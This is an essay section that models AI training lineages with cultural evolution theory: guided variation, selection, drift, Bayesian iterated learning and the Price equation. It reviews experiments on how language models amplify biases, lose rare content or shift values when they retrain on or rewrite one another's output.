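Direct, conformist and model-based bias are forms of selection. They change how often people pass on existing variants but create no new ones, so they cannot restore a variant that has disappeared. They are also weak when a variant is rare, because p(1 − p) is small when the variant's frequency, p, is low. Guided variation does not depend on existing variety, so it increases the favoured variant's frequency most when that variant is rarest, and it can bring back a variant that drift has eliminated.

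Selection also depends on how many variants are available. In simulations for *Cultural selection and biased transformation* (2020), Mesoudi had some learners copy the best trait in the previous generation. Larger populations reached the favoured value sooner because they were more likely to contain an unusually good trait. Population size made no difference when learners consistently altered the trait themselves, which he calls biased transformation. Acerbi and colleagues found the same contrast in their simulations. By analogy, having a model write more candidate answers gives the judge more to choose from but does not change the next model's own tendencies.

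Mesoudi's historical examples illustrate both processes. The sound holes of violins changed over several centuries from circles to the modern f shape, which sounds much better. Each change was small enough to be an accident of manufacture, and makers apparently copied whichever instruments sounded better. Two makers who tried to design a superior violin from scientific principles in the early 19th century produced worse ones. Bloodletting is a better candidate for attraction. In experiments, people remembered stories about it more readily than similar stories about other treatments, and accounts of accidental cuts sometimes turned into accounts of bloodletting as people retold them.

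### Can weak selection override strong attraction?

Henrich and Boyd (2002) modelled attraction and selection acting together and concluded that selection alone determines the outcome. In their example, beliefs about the moon range from 0, that it is a conscious being with moods and goals, to 1, that it is just a big rock. Mixed beliefs are possible but hard to keep in mind. Each learner picks someone to learn from and infers a belief closer to one of the extremes, depending on which side of a fixed boundary that person's belief lies. Learners are also slightly more likely to pick people who lean toward the rock view.

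In Henrich and Boyd's simulation of 200 people, the boundary between the two attractors is at 0.6, and a learner moves halfway to the nearer attractor. Someone who fully holds the rock view is 5% more likely to serve as a model than someone who holds the opposite view. The distance to the nearest extreme halves at every step, so after five steps only 3% of it is left and practically everyone holds one of two beliefs. After that, the attractors cannot change the outcome because nobody crosses the boundary, and the share of people who hold the rock view follows the equation for model-based bias with s = 0.05. Starting from 40%, that share takes about 70 steps to reach 95%. Henrich and Boyd point out that stronger attractors make the selection equation more accurate because they sort people into the two groups faster. They add that in a small population, or with very weak selection, drift can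 still leave everyone with the other belief.

Their paper also challenges the idea that inaccurate copying needs attractors to produce stable traditions. Suppose there are two possible beliefs and every learner misreads other people's beliefs 20% of the time. A belief held by 80% of people falls to 68% after one generation, 61% after two, and eventually 50%. But if each learner observes ten people and adopts whichever belief seems most common, most of the errors cancel out. When everyone holds the same belief, only about 2% of learners get it wrong. Conformity can thus preserve whichever belief is already common despite inaccurate copying, while an attractor favours a particular belief.

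Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, replied that the moon model misrepresents attraction by making it deterministic. In Sperber's theory attraction is probabilistic, so a learner usually moves toward the nearest attractor but may sometimes escape it. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe a second objection, that Henrich and Boyd assumed selection favours one of the attractors. If people instead admired a mixed view of the moon, selection would draw the population toward the middle, but with deterministic attractors the population would end up at the extreme on the same side of the boundary as the admired view.

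Claidière and Sperber made their case with a model of smoking, which Buskell describes. In the model, people smoke between 0 and 30 cigarettes a day. New smokers prefer to learn from people who smoke ten, but then tend to adjust their habit toward one of two attractors, one at 25 and one at the low end. Without the preference for ten, the population comes to match the pattern of attraction. With both the preference and the attractors, smokers cluster at ten and near the attractors. If the preference is strong enough, nearly everyone ends up around ten.

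We can make the same point by letting people cross the boundary in the moon example. Suppose that 10% of those who learn from someone with the rock view end up believing in a conscious moon, and that 2% change over in the other direction. Holders of the rock view still have a 5% advantage as models, so their share p changes to

p′ = [0.9 × 1.05p + 0.02(1 − p)]/(1 + 0.05p).

It settles at 23%, compared with 17% without the 5% advantage and 100% without any crossing. Henrich and Boyd's result is therefore correct under their assumptions but fragile. Probabilistic attraction is also the more natural assumption for language models, which can give opposite answers to the same question.

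The strength of each force depends on the case. Acerbi and Mesoudi knew of only one experiment that compared the two directly. Eriksson and Coultas took stories that varied in how disgusting they were and had people retell them from memory in one version and choose which to pass on unaltered in another. Disgusting material did better in both versions. Milder material disappeared completely when people could only choose, but some of it survived when they could only retell, so selection seems to have been the stronger force in this experiment.

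### The narrow and extended senses of attraction

This dispute is partly about what "attraction" means. Acerbi and Mesoudi observe that Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber use the word for any directional change in culture, including selection. Acerbi and Mesoudi call this the extended sense and prefer a narrow one, which covers only the changes learners make to what they receive.

In the extended sense, attraction covers almost every process except drift, so any consistent trend in a model's values would be evidence of it. This makes the test easy to apply, but the result is little help in identifying the cause. Suppose each new model in a lineage agrees with its users more than the last. The developer would want to know whether the judge rewards agreement or the models exaggerate what they learn, because the remedies are different. In the narrow sense, evidence against drift leaves both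 explanations open. For example, separate groups in Mesoudi's simulations converged on one trait when learners shared a bias toward it, but also when selection favoured the best trait and a little migration carried it from group to group.

From here on, we use *attraction* in the narrow sense and treat attraction, selection and drift as three separate processes. Acerbi and Mesoudi regard narrow attraction as identical to guided variation. Buskell disagrees, because in guided variation people first learn something faithfully and modify it later, while Sperber's transformations happen during learning itself. Acerbi and colleagues add that guided variation usually means improvement, while attraction can lead to forms that are no better for anyone. Sperber and Claidière had already proposed revising the list of forces in *Defining and explaining culture* (2008). Whether the change happens during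 or after learning matters little for language models, because we can compare a model's training data with its answers in either case. We can therefore use *guided variation* for the systematic alteration and *attractor* for the point where repeated alterations lead.

Whether a change counts as selection or transformation also depends on the unit we count. In an example from Acerbi and Mesoudi, one person has three ideas and another learns only two of them. This is selection if we count ideas, because two were passed on intact and one was not, but it is transformation if we count people, because the learner has changed the teacher's set of ideas. The same problem arises with language models when a judge discards some answers, because the remaining answers are unchanged but the mixture from which the next model learns is different. The obvious unit here is the single answer in the training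 data.

We can separate the two processes by measuring how common a value is at three stages. Suppose an old model writes 1,000 answers, of which 200 express the value. The judge keeps 60 of those and 140 of the other 800, so the value's share rises from 20% to 30%. The new model trains on the 200 chosen answers and expresses the value in 26% of its own. Selection added 10 percentage points and transformation took away 4.

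The *Price equation*, which Henrich and Boyd borrowed from evolutionary biology, expresses the same split:

w̄ Δx̄ = Cov(w, x) + E(w Δx).

Here x is 1 if an answer expresses the value and 0 if it does not, and w is 1 if the judge keeps the answer and 0 if it discards it. Δx is the change in x from an answer the judge keeps to what the new model produces after learning from it. The bar and E both mean an average, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the judge keeps answers with the value more often than others. In the example, dividing the covariance, 0.02, by w̄, 0.2, gives the 10 points. Dividing the last term, −0.008, by w̄ gives the loss of 4 points.

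This split describes one run, and some of each part may be due to chance. Only what recurs when the developer repeats the procedure counts as selection or attraction.

### How the forces correspond to AI training

Boyd and Richerson's learners choose for themselves what to copy. In AI training, a developer, judge or filter usually chooses, and the new model then learns whatever data it gets.

Preference training fits the categories least well. Scoring answers resembles direct bias, but training builds the judge's preference into the model's weights, where it can remain after the judge stops scoring. If a developer builds the next model from those weights, the preference may also shape what the new model learns from fresh data, so selection in one generation can become guided variation in the next.

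| Force | Closest step in AI training | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Guided variation | A new model shifts answers toward what its pretraining made likely, or an older model changes the slant of web pages when it rephrases them | Developers can change the model or its instructions between generations, so the direction may not stay the same |
| Direct bias | A judge or filter keeps answers because of their content | The judge is usually separate from the learner, and preference training also changes the model that writes the answers |
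| Conformist bias | A developer keeps the commonest of several answers, or samples at a low temperature, which makes likely answers likelier still | The majority is among one model's own answers and not among many independent sources |
| Model-based bias | A developer picks a teacher model for its reputation or test scores, and its other values hitch-hike | The developer may also inspect the teacher's answers, which adds direct bias |

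## Can attraction and drift be put in one model?

A new model undergoes both drift and guided variation if it learns from a limited sample of answers and leans toward some answers before it sees any. *Iterated learning*, in which each learner learns from the output of the previous one, describes both in one equation. The linguist Simon Kirby introduced the model in 2001 to study how languages get their structure. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language evolution by iterated learning with Bayesian agents*, then worked out what happens when the learners follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence.

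### A learner with a prior

Suppose a learner has to work out how often to express a certain value. Its *prior* is what it favours before it sees any data. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, describe the prior with a Beta distribution, which gives each possible share x a weight proportional to

x^(a−1) (1 − x)^(b−1).

The prior works like a + b imaginary answers that the learner has already seen, a of which endorse the value. Its mean is m = a/(a + b), and the larger a + b is, the less real answers shift the learner's estimate away from that mean.

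The old model now writes N answers (the n of the Wright-Fisher formulas), and k of them endorse the value. If the true share were x, the probability of that result would be proportional to x^k (1 − x)^(N−k). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior, which gives another Beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + N − k in place of b. The learner adopts the mean of this *posterior*,

(k + a)/(N + a + b),

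and writes N answers of its own for the next learner.

If the old model expresses the value in a share p of its answers, k is Np on average. Substituting this gives the expected share in the next generation:

E(p′) = p + μ(m − p), where μ = (a + b)/(N + a + b).

Each generation therefore moves the share a fraction μ of the way toward the prior mean, m. This is guided variation with m as its end point. Sampling adds noise because k varies from one batch of answers to the next, which gives the new share a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p))/(N + a + b).

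### A worked example

Let a = b = 1 and N = 98. This prior treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, so its mean is 50%. The learner adopts (k + 1)/100. The pull toward 50% closes 2% of the remaining gap each generation, so closing half the gap takes about 34 generations. Near 50%, the noise is about 5 percentage points per generation.

A lineage that starts at 80% has an expected share of 79.4% after one generation, with a standard deviation of 4 points, so the pull is too small to see in a single step. After ten generations, the expected share is 74.5% and the standard deviation is 12 points, so roughly a third of such lineages would be above 80% despite the downward pull. After 200 generations, the starting point hardly matters, and the expected share is within a point of 50%.

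The table compares this prior with a weaker and a stronger one, again with 98 answers per generation.

| Prior | Share adopted after 78 endorsements in 98 answers | Gap closed per generation | Generations to close half the gap | Noise per generation near 50% | Long-run standard deviation between lineages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 0.1 | 79.5% | 0.2% | 340 | 5.0 points | 42 points |
| a = b = 1 | 79.0% | 2% | 34 | 5.0 points | 22 points |
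| a = b = 5 | 76.9% | 9% | 7 | 4.6 points | 11 points |

After one generation the three learners are almost impossible to tell apart, yet their lineages end up very different. Reali and Griffiths found the same thing when they had people learn names for objects from inconsistent examples, then used each person's answers as the next person's examples. One generation of answers revealed no bias toward consistent naming, but the bias became very clear after a few generations. By analogy, a developer who checks that a new model closely matches its training data has learned little about how later generations will turn out.

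With a large dataset, a prior can be relatively small and still outweigh chance. At 80%, with a prior mean of 50%, the pull in one generation exceeds the noise once a + b is greater than about 1.3√N. That threshold is about 13 imaginary answers when N is 98 and about 300 when N is 50,000. A prior worth 1,000 answers would be only a fiftieth the size of a 50,000-answer dataset, but its pull would still exceed the noise at every step.

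### The same model in genetics

We can rewrite the adopted share as

(1 − μ)(k/N) + μm.

In the worked example, each answer the new model writes has a 98% chance of being a copy of a random training answer. It has a 2% chance of being a fresh answer that ignores the training data and endorses the value half the time. Geneticists know this process as the Wright-Fisher model with mutation. Reali and Griffiths proved the equivalence, and in *Words as alleles* (2010) they used it to define a neutral model of language change. That model reproduces the S-shaped curve along which new forms replace old ones, the distribution of word frequencies, and the relationship between a word's frequency and its risk of extinction. (Neutrality in their sense allows mutation, whereas pure drift has none.)

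In 2011, researchers who worked with neutral models commented that the Bayesian layer was unnecessary. Random copying with a suitable rate of innovation does predict exactly the same shares, but Bayes' rule also predicts how that rate depends on the amount of data, which a developer could test. Suppose a base model expresses a value in 50% of its answers, and after training on 1,000 answers, 80% of which express the value, it does so in 74%. Training has left a fifth of the gap between 50% and 80%, so the innovation rate μ is 0.2 and the prior carries as much weight as 250 answers. With 4,000 training answers, μ should fall to about 0.06 and the new share should be about 78%. If the innovation rate were fixed, the share would again be 74%.

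### Convergence to the prior

Griffiths and Kalish studied learners who pick a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability, instead of adopting the posterior mean. They proved that in a chain of such learners, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges over the generations to the prior probability of that hypothesis, whatever the first learner saw.

Suppose one learner's hypothesis is a random draw from the prior. The learner produces data from it, and the next learner draws a hypothesis from the posterior given those data. By Bayes' rule, the new hypothesis has the same probability distribution as the one that produced the data, so it also follows the prior. Once a chain of learners reaches this distribution, it stays there. The theory of Markov chains (processes in which the next state depends only on the present one) guarantees that the chain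 converges to this distribution from any start, provided learners can eventually move from any hypothesis to any other and don't go round in a fixed cycle. The amount of data affects the speed of convergence but not the final distribution.

Griffiths and Kalish warn against treating the prior as innate. The prior covers everything that makes a hypothesis easy to adopt, including data from other domains and limits on memory. For a language model, that would include whatever it absorbed in pretraining.

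### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

Learners who always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability exaggerate the prior. Griffiths and Kalish show this with learners who choose between two languages after hearing one utterance. Suppose the languages agree about half of all objects, speakers make errors 5% of the time, and the first language has a prior probability of 60%. Half the time, the utterance fits both languages equally well. In those cases, a learner who samples from the posterior picks the first language 60% of the time, while one who maximizes always picks it. By Griffiths and Kalish's equations, samplers speak the first language in 60% of generations in the long run, and maximizers in 95%. Any prior between 50% and 95% would give the same result for maximizers, so their behaviour would show which language they favour but not how strongly.

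The way a learner picks its hypothesis matters for shares too. With a = b = 1 and 98 answers, learners who adopt the posterior mean end up scattered around 50%, and learners who sample end up at every share equally often. But the single most probable share under this flat prior is k/98, which is exact copying. A lineage of learners who adopt it undergoes pure drift and finishes at 0% or 100%. So the prior alone does not determine the outcome. (Reali and Griffiths call the posterior mean the "MAP" estimate, a name that usually refers to the most probable hypothesis.)

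When the prior favors one variant, maximizers exaggerate that preference. In the simulations in Mesoudi's *Model 16*, each learner observed ten utterances, and the prior mildly favored one variant (a = 2, b = 1). After 20 generations, the favored variant made up nine or ten of the ten utterances far more often among maximizers than the prior implied.

### Weak priors and extreme lineages

A weak prior can still lead to extreme results. Mesoudi also ran 10,000 chains of samplers with a = b = 0.1, all starting from five endorsements in ten. The average stayed at five, but most chains soon reached zero or ten. The formula for the prior implies that, in the long run, about 77% of learners in such chains give the same answer all ten times. The prior carries only as much weight as a fifth of one answer, so it does almost nothing to stop drift from taking a chain to one end, and only rarely brings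 it back.

The same happens when the prior favours one side. If the prior has a mean of 20% but carries only a tenth of the weight of one answer, roughly one lineage in five will be near 100% at any time and most of the others near zero. The average is 20%, but hardly any lineage is at that value. This looks like fixation under pure drift, except that the prior, rather than the starting share, sets the proportion of lineages near 100%, and a lineage at one extreme can eventually cross to the other.

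A Beta prior with a and b below 1 can also be interpreted as a learner's expectation that speakers are consistent, because it puts most of its weight near 0% and 100%. Reali and Griffiths's participants behaved as if they had this kind of prior.

Convergence to the prior also requires every learner to have the same prior. Mesoudi reproduced a 2018 result by Navarro and colleagues in which half the learners have a weak prior for high shares (a = 2, b = 1) and half have a strong prior for low shares (a = 1, b = 10). The strong prior has more influence on the chain, which settles on neither prior nor their average. When 95% of learners were maximizers with a flat prior and 5% had an extreme bias (a = 1, b = 100), the minority skewed the whole chain because the flat-prior learners passed on its distortions unchanged.

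### Adding a judge

These models contain no selection, because every answer the old model writes is equally likely to reach the learner. If a judge chooses which answers reach the learner, we can use the Price equation to separate the judge's effect from the prior's.

In the worked example, suppose the old model expresses the value in 60% of its answers, and 65 of the 98 answers in the sample happen to endorse it. The learner adopts a rate of 66%, because the sample raised the rate by 6.3 points and the prior lowered it by 0.3. No judge was involved, so the 6.3 points in the equation's selection term are due entirely to chance.

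Now suppose a judge is 5% more likely to keep answers that endorse the value. If we ignore chance, the share settles at about 83%, compared with 50% without the judge. At that point, selection adds 0.7 percentage points each generation and the prior removes the same amount. Recording only the share would show no change, while the Price equation would show both effects. But the equation is a method of accounting, and it can't predict the next generation unless we know how the judge and the learner will behave.

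### Iterated learning in language models

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied this theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. In their version, each generation has three phases. A new model learns from its predecessor's examples, tests or refines what it has learned by carrying out a task, and writes examples for its successor. They assume that the task rules out some hypotheses and that the model then picks the most probable one left.

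Ren and colleagues proved that if all generations have the same prior, the learners eventually become certain of one hypothesis, which is a peak of the prior among the hypotheses the filter allows. This may be only a local peak, so lineages with different starting points could end at different hypotheses. The proof treats iterated learning as a form of expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between filling in missing data and re-estimating the hypothesis. Complete certainty is too strong a conclusion when learners see little data. For maximizers of this kind, Griffiths and Kalish found only that the long-run distribution centres approximately on the prior's peak, with some scatter. Ren and colleagues' proof relies on that weaker result when each learner sees a single example.

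Their most direct test used a reasoning puzzle in which some objects turn on a light. A model saw a few combinations of objects, wrote down a rule that labelled each object "on", "off" or "undetermined", and generated new combinations for the next model to learn from. The models learned only from examples in their prompts, so no weights changed. Five objects with three possible labels each give 243 possible rules. The uncertainty in the models' choice among these rules fell almost to zero over the generations, and faster at lower sampling temperatures.

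To create a known bias, Ren and colleagues renamed one object "screen" and added a sentence to the instructions, such as "Turn off the screen after the experiment." This made rules with the screen "off" more likely from the start, although the true rule didn't determine the screen's state. They tried six strengths of bias. When the examples gave weak evidence about the rule, five of the six lineages became practically certain that the screen was off. Stronger evidence made this certainty harder to reach, as the Beta model would predict.

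In another version, the correct rule did have the screen off, but the eight starting examples fitted a rival rule equally well. Without checking, 0% to 30% of lineages, depending on the model, ended with a rule that explained all eight examples and had the screen off. When an outside program checked each proposed rule against the examples and the model could revise it, 30% to 55% did. Copying alone amplified the useful bias in many lineages but also let errors build up.

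In a further experiment, models invented 20 acronyms in each generation. Ren and colleagues expected a bias toward acronyms that are common English words, since these would often have appeared in pretraining data. When 10% of the starting acronyms were common words, the share rose to 44% by the end, and starting shares of 20% to 50% all rose above 92%. Ren and colleagues then passed on only acronyms that were not common words, which weakened the bias but did not reverse it. The final shares ranged from 22% to 50%, much lower than with unfiltered copying, but in three of the five cases still higher than at the start.

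Ren and colleagues changed model weights only in their last experiment, where they repeatedly trained Llama-2-7B with direct preference optimization, a form of preference training. In each round the model wrote several answers and another language model ranked them by helpfulness. The answers grew steadily longer, and became much longer than those of a model given preference training without repeated rounds. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth with little loss of helpfulness, but demanding brevity very strongly made the answers much less helpful. This is weaker evidence for convergence to a prior than the puzzle is, because a judge that favors long answers would produce the same trend by selection, and the researchers did not measure the effects of selection and the prior separately.

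### Where trained networks may differ

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that practical training breaks several of their assumptions. Developers usually stop training before a model has fully learned its data, so the model does not carry out an exact Bayesian update. Filters rerank answers more often than they rule out hypotheses. Generations also differ in their priors. Ren and colleagues mixed models from different companies, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, and still saw amplification, which suggests that the models only need to be biased in the same direction. But if a developer trains each new model from the previous one's weights, the prior itself changes along the lineage, and the lineage may have no fixed point to converge to.

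The number of imaginary answers a prior is worth also depends on how the network is trained. Going through the same data three times instead of once, or making larger adjustments at each step, would probably move the model further from its starting tendencies, so the 250 answers in the earlier example would apply to only one training recipe.

Subliminal learning violates a more basic assumption of the Beta model, that only answers bearing on a value can change it. Under this assumption, a learner that sees no such answers keeps its prior mean. Yet Cloud and colleagues' student models acquired a preference for an animal from lists of numbers. Training a network on data about one subject can change its answers about another, and a model of a single value leaves this out.

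Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, came closer to the theory's conditions with trained weights. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations on 50,000 passages each time, restarting each generation from the same base model so that every learner had the same prior. Among other things, they measured how systematically sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, this score peaked at 0.47 in generation 3 and fell to 0.31 by generation 10. When they started from artificially regular text, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33.

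The one-value Beta model can't produce such a path, because its expected share always moves toward the prior mean. This limit may come from following only one quantity at a time. A score that combines many features can rise and then fall while each feature moves steadily toward its own end point at its own speed. Guo and colleagues describe the link between Bayesian learners and language models as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

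## What happens when models learn from or rewrite each other's output without a filter?

In most of Ren and colleagues' experiments, an unchanged model read its predecessor's output in a prompt, while Guo and colleagues retrained a model in every generation. In a *rewriting chain*, a model rewrites a text, a fresh copy of the same model rewrites the result, and so on, as in the game of telephone. Each rewrite is a step rather than a generation because the model learns nothing from it, so the text changes but the model's values stay the same. In a *retraining chain*, each model's output becomes training data for the next, so the models' values can change.

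Developers train new models on rewritten text, as Arcee did with its rephrased web pages, so any slant that the rewriting model adds goes into the next model's training data. In the experiments below, nobody filters the output between steps or generations.

### Estimating an attractor from rewritten texts

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) started chains from 20 human-written scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. At each step, a model did one of three tasks: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-70B, and ran five 50-step chains for each combination of model, task and starting text. Software scored the texts for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

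To locate an attractor, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a text's score after 50 steps, y(50), from its starting score, y(0):

y(50) = I + s y(0).

If the same line holds for every later 50 steps, the scores approach the attractor's position, I/(1 − s). The attractor's strength is 1 − s. Suppose I is 0.3 and s is 0.4 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. The attractor is then at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.6. A text that starts at −0.5 will on average reach 0.1 after 50 steps and 0.34 after 100.

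The expected share in the Beta model also follows a straight line, so the two measures are easy to compare. A learner that closes 2% of the gap at each step would produce a strength of 0.64 over 50 steps. Pure drift would give a slope s of 1 and a strength of zero.

Perez and colleagues found a converging line for every combination of model, task and property. That alone is modest evidence, because random error in the starting scores also flattens the line and makes attraction look stronger than it is. A single line can also represent only one attractor. The two Llama models' positivity scores ended up in two clusters, so the estimated attractor may lie between them, where there are few texts. As a check, the researchers estimated the attractors from the first ten steps alone and judged by eye that these estimates matched the texts at step 50.

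### Where the texts ended up

Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell almost to zero. Positivity changed little when models rephrased a text, but its attractor was higher when they took inspiration from the text or continued it. Length had no common end point, since GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B shortened the texts on average while Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. Reading difficulty was about the same after one rewrite but changed greatly over many.

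The task made a large difference to how the text changed. One chain began with an angry message from a Vietnam veteran to a former friend. After 50 rephrasings by GPT-3.5, the message still ended the friendship and listed the same complaints. After 50 rounds of taking inspiration, it had become an appeal for empathy and authentic relationships, and after 50 continuations, a farewell to a dead friend. Across all models, continuing produced the strongest attraction and rephrasing the weakest. When developers have a model rephrase web pages once, with an instruction to keep the meaning, the changes should therefore be much smaller than in the most dramatic examples.

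A model's output after one step can also be a poor guide to its output after many. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but by the ninth step Llama3-8B's were much less toxic. Reali and Griffiths saw a similarly delayed effect in people.

Perez and colleagues also compared two chat models with their base versions, which had not been fine-tuned for chat. Fine-tuning strengthened the attraction toward low toxicity but hardly moved the attractor's position, so the pretraining data may already favor low toxicity. It also lowered the attractor for length and raised the one for difficulty. Training and the instruction are therefore both factors of attraction, and a developer can change both.

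Texts did not always stay near an attractor. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier pilot that followed one chain of 50 stories. The stories stayed within a small range of meanings from step 14 to step 41, then left it. This fits Sperber's idea that a learner can sometimes escape an attractor, but with only one chain, the long stay could also be due to chance.

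### Selection inside a summary

A model that shortens a text has to leave something out, so selection happens even without a separate judge. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT stories from five earlier studies of people. They asked it to shorten each story, fed the summary back with the same request, and stopped after three steps. They preregistered their predictions and ran each chain five times.

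ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people did. In a story about a married couple, it kept about 6 percentage points more details that fitted gender stereotypes than details that did not. The advantage was about 12 points for negative over positive events, 32 points for social over non-social information, and 52 points for warnings of danger in a product report. In two invented creation myths, it favoured social relationships, negative events, and biologically impossible events such as hairs turning into spiders.

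Most of these results are direct bias, because ChatGPT kept some details and dropped others. One was a transformation, in which ChatGPT mostly resolved ambiguous events negatively. For example, a story mentioned a man "taking" an old woman's bag, which could mean he was helping her or robbing her. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the biases to the training text, which people had shaped by passing on some kinds of content more than others. Nearly all the change happened in the first summary, so one round of summarising is enough to put these biases into a training set.

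Selection also depends on what else is in the text. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash pass on "the important parts" of a message 100 times, and ran 100 chains for each starting message. Some messages contained four arguments, either about allowing apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family houses or about letting a controversial speaker appear at a university. Each side had one strong argument and one weak one, classified using earlier research on persuasion.

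When the arguments were passed on together, 25% of the key content of the strong arguments remained after 100 steps, compared with 14% for the weak ones. The difference nearly disappeared when each argument was passed on alone. For example, the weak argument that denser housing reduces car emissions retained 34% of its content alone but only 14% alongside the other three. Grouping the arguments reduced the share retained by an average of 15 percentage points for the weak arguments and 3 for the strong ones, though with only eight arguments this difference was not statistically significant.

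On average, rewriting in this experiment did not favour either side of a political question. Arguments in favour kept 19% of their content and arguments against kept 20%. However, the reported test statistics imply that the gap between the two sides had a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points across the housing chains, so many chains ended up noticeably one-sided. Drift would produce this pattern, in which chains lean either way with no average direction. Gemini's rewriting therefore seems to combine consistent selection for strong arguments with mostly random changes in the balance between the sides.

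### Convergence in certainty and emotion

Ghafouri and Ferrara found much clearer attraction when they varied how confident a text sounded. They wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. The starting confidence scores ran from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale of 0 to 10, and after 100 steps all ten versions averaged close to 4.4. The gap between the more tentative half and the more confident half shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, which corresponds to an attraction strength of about 0.92 on Perez and colleagues' measure. Drift would have spread the chains apart and left each version's average where it started.

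Emotions did not all converge in this way. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a post about changing jobs, each with a different emotion. After 100 steps, an AI judge still identified anger in 94% of the angry chains and anxiety in 96% of the anxious ones. But only 4% of the disgusted posts still expressed mainly disgust, while 61% expressed hope. One more rewrite, with the instruction changed to address a human reader, had a larger effect than the previous 100 steps. It cut the anxious posts from 96% to 27% and turned most of the others hopeful.

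These results don't necessarily contradict ChatGPT's bias toward negative events, because the two experiments measured different things. A summary can keep the report of a theft and still describe it calmly. The models and instructions also differed, so neither result shows that language models generally tend toward good or bad news.

Views can disappear even if a model does not take sides. Another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's texts set out three views of how organisations should handle personal data. After 100 steps, a keyword count found an average of only 0.91 of these views, though it may have missed some that Gemini had reworded. The share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off fell from 100% to 59%, and many texts now presented the question as a framework with "pillars" or "dimensions" instead of as a disagreement between people. On a scale from 1 (balanced) to 5 (openly prescriptive),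 the average rose only from 1.04 to 1.88, but the standard deviation was 1.46, so some texts had become strongly prescriptive.

### Early GPT-3 and other countries' values

Before anyone ran these long chains, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022), in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, studied how a single round of summarizing by GPT-3 affected the values in a text. They used an early version that had little training in how to behave and whose training text was over 93% English. The researchers, who came from several countries, chose texts with a clear moral or political stance, had GPT-3 summarize each original three to five times, and judged the summaries themselves.

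GPT-3 turned part of Australia's firearms law into a warning about lost liberties. It also turned a speech in which Angela Merkel defended the admission of refugees into a case for limiting immigration, and an official French text on secularism into an anti-Muslim manifesto. Johnson and colleagues compared such changes with World Values Survey results and concluded that the altered values tended to match dominant American ones. In the survey, for example, 69.5% of American respondents preferred freedom to security, compared with 51.2% of Australians.

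Some texts kept their values, including a UNESCO recommendation on AI and climate change and part of a speech by Tarana Burke, who founded the #MeToo movement. In the published version, *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026), Johnson and colleagues suggest that the consensus language of international bodies protects a text against changes to its values. But in the 2022 tests, GPT-3 gave an anti-abortion slant to a UN convention that supports women's reproductive choices.

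*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the American accent as GPT-3's "normative centre of gravity", which comes close to calling it an attractor. The tests are too small and selective to establish one. Some of the outputs look like failures of comprehension, such as a French summary that described a passage by Simone de Beauvoir as a call to rape. GPT-3 also failed to reproduce the message of a speech by Malcolm X, even though he was American. To demonstrate an attractor, researchers would need to start from many stances on the same question, some of them more "American" than the proposed end point, and show that repeated rewriting makes them converge on that end point from both sides.

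### Comparing retrained models with pure drift

The Wright-Fisher model provides an exact baseline for retraining. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, first applied it to trigram models similar to the one Riis ran on Doyle, Austen and Darwin. After 12 generations in which each model trained only on its predecessor's text, a lineage that began with Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* kept 20% of its rare words, and one that began with *Moby-Dick* kept 18%. A simulation of pure drift, which Le did not adjust to fit the results, gave the same two figures.

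Drift alone did not explain how many rare words survived when Le trained OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, on model-written text. Le started from Wikipedia text and in every generation fine-tuned the original OPT-125m on 4,000 short passages that the previous model had written. The models wrote without human-written prompts, and Le sampled from their unchanged probabilities. After ten generations, the text contained 59% of the original rare words, while drift predicted 33%. The first copy, however, contained 75%, slightly less than the 78% that drift predicted.

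The extra words probably come from OPT's pretraining, which can restore a word missing from one generation's passages, as fresh answers from the prior do in the Beta model. But the words did not keep their proper use. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts human text, rose from 47 to 102, so a count of surviving words would have understated how much the lineage had degraded.

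Gilestro calls learners like this *smoothing* and uses *sharpening* for learners like the image network that collapsed to one kind of digit. In the Wright-Fisher model, adding mutation toward a prior imitates smoothing, and lowering the temperature imitates sharpening.

In cultural evolution terms, smoothing is guided variation, which can bring back a lost minority stance. Sharpening resembles conformist bias, which removes a minority stance faster than chance would. Gilestro also warns that a smoothing network can keep every variant but in the wrong proportions, so comparing whole distributions is safer than checking whether a variant still occurs.

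Sampling settings can also make common outputs more common and rare ones rarer. Guo and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and left out the least likely tokens. Even without that cut-off, a temperature of 0.8 would reduce a one-word answer with a 20% share to 15% in one generation and to about 1.4% in five, if each model copied its data exactly. The losses in their unfiltered lineages therefore don't measure drift alone or the models' priors alone.

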